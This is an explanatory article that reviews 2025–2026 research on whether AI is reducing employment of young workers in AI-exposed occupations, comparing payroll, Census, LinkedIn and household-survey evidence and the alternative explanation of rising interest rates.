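The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US, which include workers' ages, job titles and employers. They sorted occupations into quintiles by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and tracked employment in each quintile by age. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed ones. For older workers, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

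The 16% comes from a model that controls for anything that affects a whole firm in a given month. If a software company hires less in every department because borrowing has become expensive, the model removes the shared part of the slowdown. It can't remove a shock that affects only some occupations within the firm, such as a cutback in programmers after the firm hired too many during the pandemic.

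### The August 2026 revision

With data through June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grown about 10% in the other three (89 is 19% less than 110). They calculated this gap without controls, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 16%. Without controls, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

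The team prefers the new measure because it requires no modeling choices. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement* that, after they improved their data processing, the older measure's estimates with firm-level controls depended more on how they set up the model.

The gap comes mostly from hiring. Firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but those already in them did not quit or lose their jobs more often than before. The declines were larger in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation went with about 10 points less employment growth, and the link weakened steadily with age. Using Claude to augment work showed no such link. This pattern is probably the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because neither interest rates nor remote work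 would obviously produce it. But it relies on data from Claude, whose users are unlike the workforce as a whole.

The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal, and some of their own checks support this caution. When they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles falls from 18 points to 9 and is only weakly significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But if AI is best at the kind of work people learn in college, the control removes part of AI's real effect.

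The pandemic explains only part of the gap. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations well below their relative position before the pandemic.

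The ADP result looks fairly solid for white-collar industries but much less so for the economy as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the overall gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weighted its 2024 survey.

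### Government records

Two Census Bureau papers use data that don't depend on which firms use ADP. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used records linking workers to employers to compare industries state by state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Again, the main cause was fewer hires. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the workforce was smaller. Eight hires into a staff of 80 is the same rate as ten into a staff of 100.

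The second paper, *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), sorts people by what they studied. This matters because studies of occupations count a computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop as a shop worker. Orr, Tucker and Warren scored each college major by how exposed to AI its graduates' usual jobs had been, then compared successive graduating classes. *Graduating Into Disruption* reports that, for the most exposed tenth of majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13% after ChatGPT's release.

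*College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors* (Gioino, 2026) attributes about half of the earnings loss to lower pay within the industries that hired these graduates, and the other half to graduates moving into lower-paying industries. The gaps shrank as people got further from graduation but did not close.

The paper can't separate AI from other causes. *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* (Hill 2026) points out that earnings in the most exposed group began to weaken before ChatGPT. Hill long thought it was too early to tell whether AI was making things worse for people starting their careers, but now considers it increasingly likely. That judgment seems fair, since the payroll and government records broadly agree, although the studies are not fully independent, because Tucker worked on both Census papers and all three studies rely on exposure scores.

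### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the Stanford team is wrong to blame AI for the decline in employment. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, so they have an interest in the answer. They found that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Nearly half of the employment decline in the two occupations the Stanford paper highlights, software engineering and customer service, had happened by June 2023. Few large firms could have reorganized their staff around AI by then, since OpenAI did not launch a version of ChatGPT for companies until that August.

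They also offer a reason why a general hiring slowdown would look like a problem for the young. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and neither hires nor fires anyone for a year, its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group of 22- to 25-year-olds shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. In the postings data, junior and senior openings fell roughly in parallel, which fits this account better than it fits AI replacing beginners.

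The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) replied in February that, with firm-level controls, the employment changes start later, keep growing and don't reverse. The August revision adds that the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where aging should affect exposed and less exposed occupations more equally.

The effect of interest rates is harder to settle. Controlling for occupations' sensitivity to rates barely changes the Stanford estimate, but the sensitivity scores predate 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment to monetary policy. Frank and colleagues, using unemployment claims, found that AI explained almost nothing once they accounted for interest rates, but many new graduates can't claim benefits and so don't appear in those records.

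Frank and colleagues therefore also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study graduates. Months before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier classes had. They were also getting fewer well-paid jobs, so the problem went beyond work that AI can do. After the release, graduates whose courses had covered more AI-exposed skills found their first jobs slightly faster, which is not what we'd expect if AI had made those skills worthless.

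Rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom probably explain much of how the decline began. They don't explain well why the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after rates had peaked, and the LinkedIn data don't cover that later period because they end in December 2024. Frank and colleagues also note that AI improved gradually, so no single date divides "before AI" from "after AI". This is a problem for studies that treat November 2022 as the start, but it also means that a decline that began without AI could have continued because of it.

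Researchers disagree about the evidence even within the Federal Reserve System. The New York Fed found little sign in job postings of a distinct AI-driven fall in demand for workers. Smith (2026) concludes in the Dallas Fed article *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it does more efficiently than people.

### What the household survey shows about the young

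The CPS data, which the Lab uses, are less alarming. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization, found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force or moving to less exposed occupations more often than before. Unemployment had risen gradually among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not their occupations were exposed.

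On two of the five exposure measures tested, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Both measures use language models to rate tasks.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at the summer of 2026, by which time they thought firms might be using enough AI for its effects to show. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

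These results conflict less than they seem to with the payroll and Census findings. A graduate who wanted to write software and now waits tables is employed, so the unemployment rate doesn't capture the change. Averages over all graduates also hide what happens in a few majors. If the most exposed majors produce a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall in those graduates' employment rate lowers the overall rate by only half a point, which the CPS could easily miss.

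### A small fire on the stove

In their Brookings article, the Lab's researchers say that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but would clearly detect a burning house. To see how large a change the index of dissimilarity can miss, suppose young workers in exposed jobs make up 2% of all employment and their number falls by 16%, or 0.32% of all workers. If those who left all moved to less exposed occupations, the index would change by at most about 0.3 percentage points. If they stopped working, it would change by slightly less. If employers replaced them with older workers in the same occupations, it would not change at all, because the index does not measure age.

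The 2% may be too low. In the ADP sample, just under 10% of workers are 22 to 25 years old, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles in November 2022, so this group is at most 5.7% of the sample. A 19% shortfall in the group is about 1.1% of all workers in the sample. The national figure is probably smaller, because ADP's clients employ more people in exposed occupations than the average firm does. But even a full percentage point would only match the reported difference between the AI and internet periods, which the Lab could not attribute to AI.

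The Lab's exposure groups have the same limitation. Across all ages, employment in the ADP sample grew about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 4% in the most exposed quintile. If that quintile began with 20% of workers, it would have ended with 19.6%. The same payroll records therefore show both a steep fall among the young and a nearly steady share of exposed workers. The first of the six facts in the Stanford team's paper is that there is no sign of widespread job displacement.

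So the two sets of findings are compatible, and the Lab's results are not evidence against the Stanford study. The Lab did compare the jobs of younger and older graduates directly, but the survey included too few people to settle the matter.

### Other things the index can miss

Slower hiring affects the index only after it shrinks an occupation's share, which can take years if existing workers stay. Payroll records and job postings show it sooner. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend. The report's researchers say the gap comes from firms not hiring workers rather than laying them off. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings was also 3% to 8% lower than usual.

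The 1.5 million figure depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers caution that interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of the gap. The actual change is easier to interpret. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. If total employment was about 160 million at the start, the white-collar share fell by about 0.9 points. The index would register a shift of that size but could not show what caused it.

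A national average can also hide layoffs in one region or group, which unemployment claims would show. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026, much as the Lab found nationally. But claims had risen and stayed high among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in the technology sector. This suggests that layoffs are contributing alongside weaker hiring, at least in California, though a slump in technology would produce much the same pattern. In the tracker's September update, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4% or 9%, depending on the exposure measure.

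The index doesn't cover pay either, though payroll and tax records do. The Stanford team found little difference in base salaries between more and less exposed workers, but its data leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Tucker found that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries.

AI can also change what people do at work without changing their occupation. Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite a survey in which about 27% of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks, while roughly 95% of firms reported no net effect on employment. To see such changes, researchers would need repeated records of the tasks people do in each job and at each level of seniority. Iscenko and Curto Millet call these data a "critical missing piece."

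Grouping workers by their exposure to AI can mislead if the person who loses a job isn't the one whose tasks AI takes over. In an example from Eckhardt and Goldschlag, a firm has one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, which leaves that worker time to do some of the others' work. The firm then lets one of the others go, even though that person was less exposed to AI. Only records of AI use and staffing inside firms could reliably show such job losses.

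Small samples limit what researchers can do with the CPS. Suppose the survey reaches 60,000 workers in a month, and 2% of them, or 1,200, are young people in exposed jobs. If they were spread evenly over 100 occupations, each would have 12. A 16% fall would remove about two of those 12, which could easily happen by chance. The same fall across the whole group would reduce it from 1,200 to about 1,000, which would probably stand out. The survey is therefore more useful for studying exposed young workers as a group than for studying young translators or programmers. The Stanford team found the CPS very noisy when it broke the data down by both age and occupation.

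### Weak signals

Kolko reviewed the research for Brookings in early 2026, found it inconclusive, and thought it premature to claim that AI had harmed particular groups. Since then, the Stanford gap has widened and the Census papers have appeared. It is now hard to doubt that young people entering exposed work are doing worse than their peers, but it is still premature to claim that AI is the cause.

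Kolko argues more broadly that early findings are weak evidence about the future, whether or not they show an effect. Fewer than a fifth of firms were using AI, and earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, so finding no effect now is a poor guide to what will happen once more firms adopt it. AI is also improving so fast that even a solid result about today's models may soon be out of date. A decline in employment among young programmers could spread to other jobs, or it could be limited to the first few years.

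Kolko also warns of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. Researchers have good data on existing occupations and have mostly asked whether employers want fewer people in them. They know much less about whether AI changes how many people want to work, or how easily people find jobs. New occupations are another gap, because they have no exposure scores until someone adds them to the classification.
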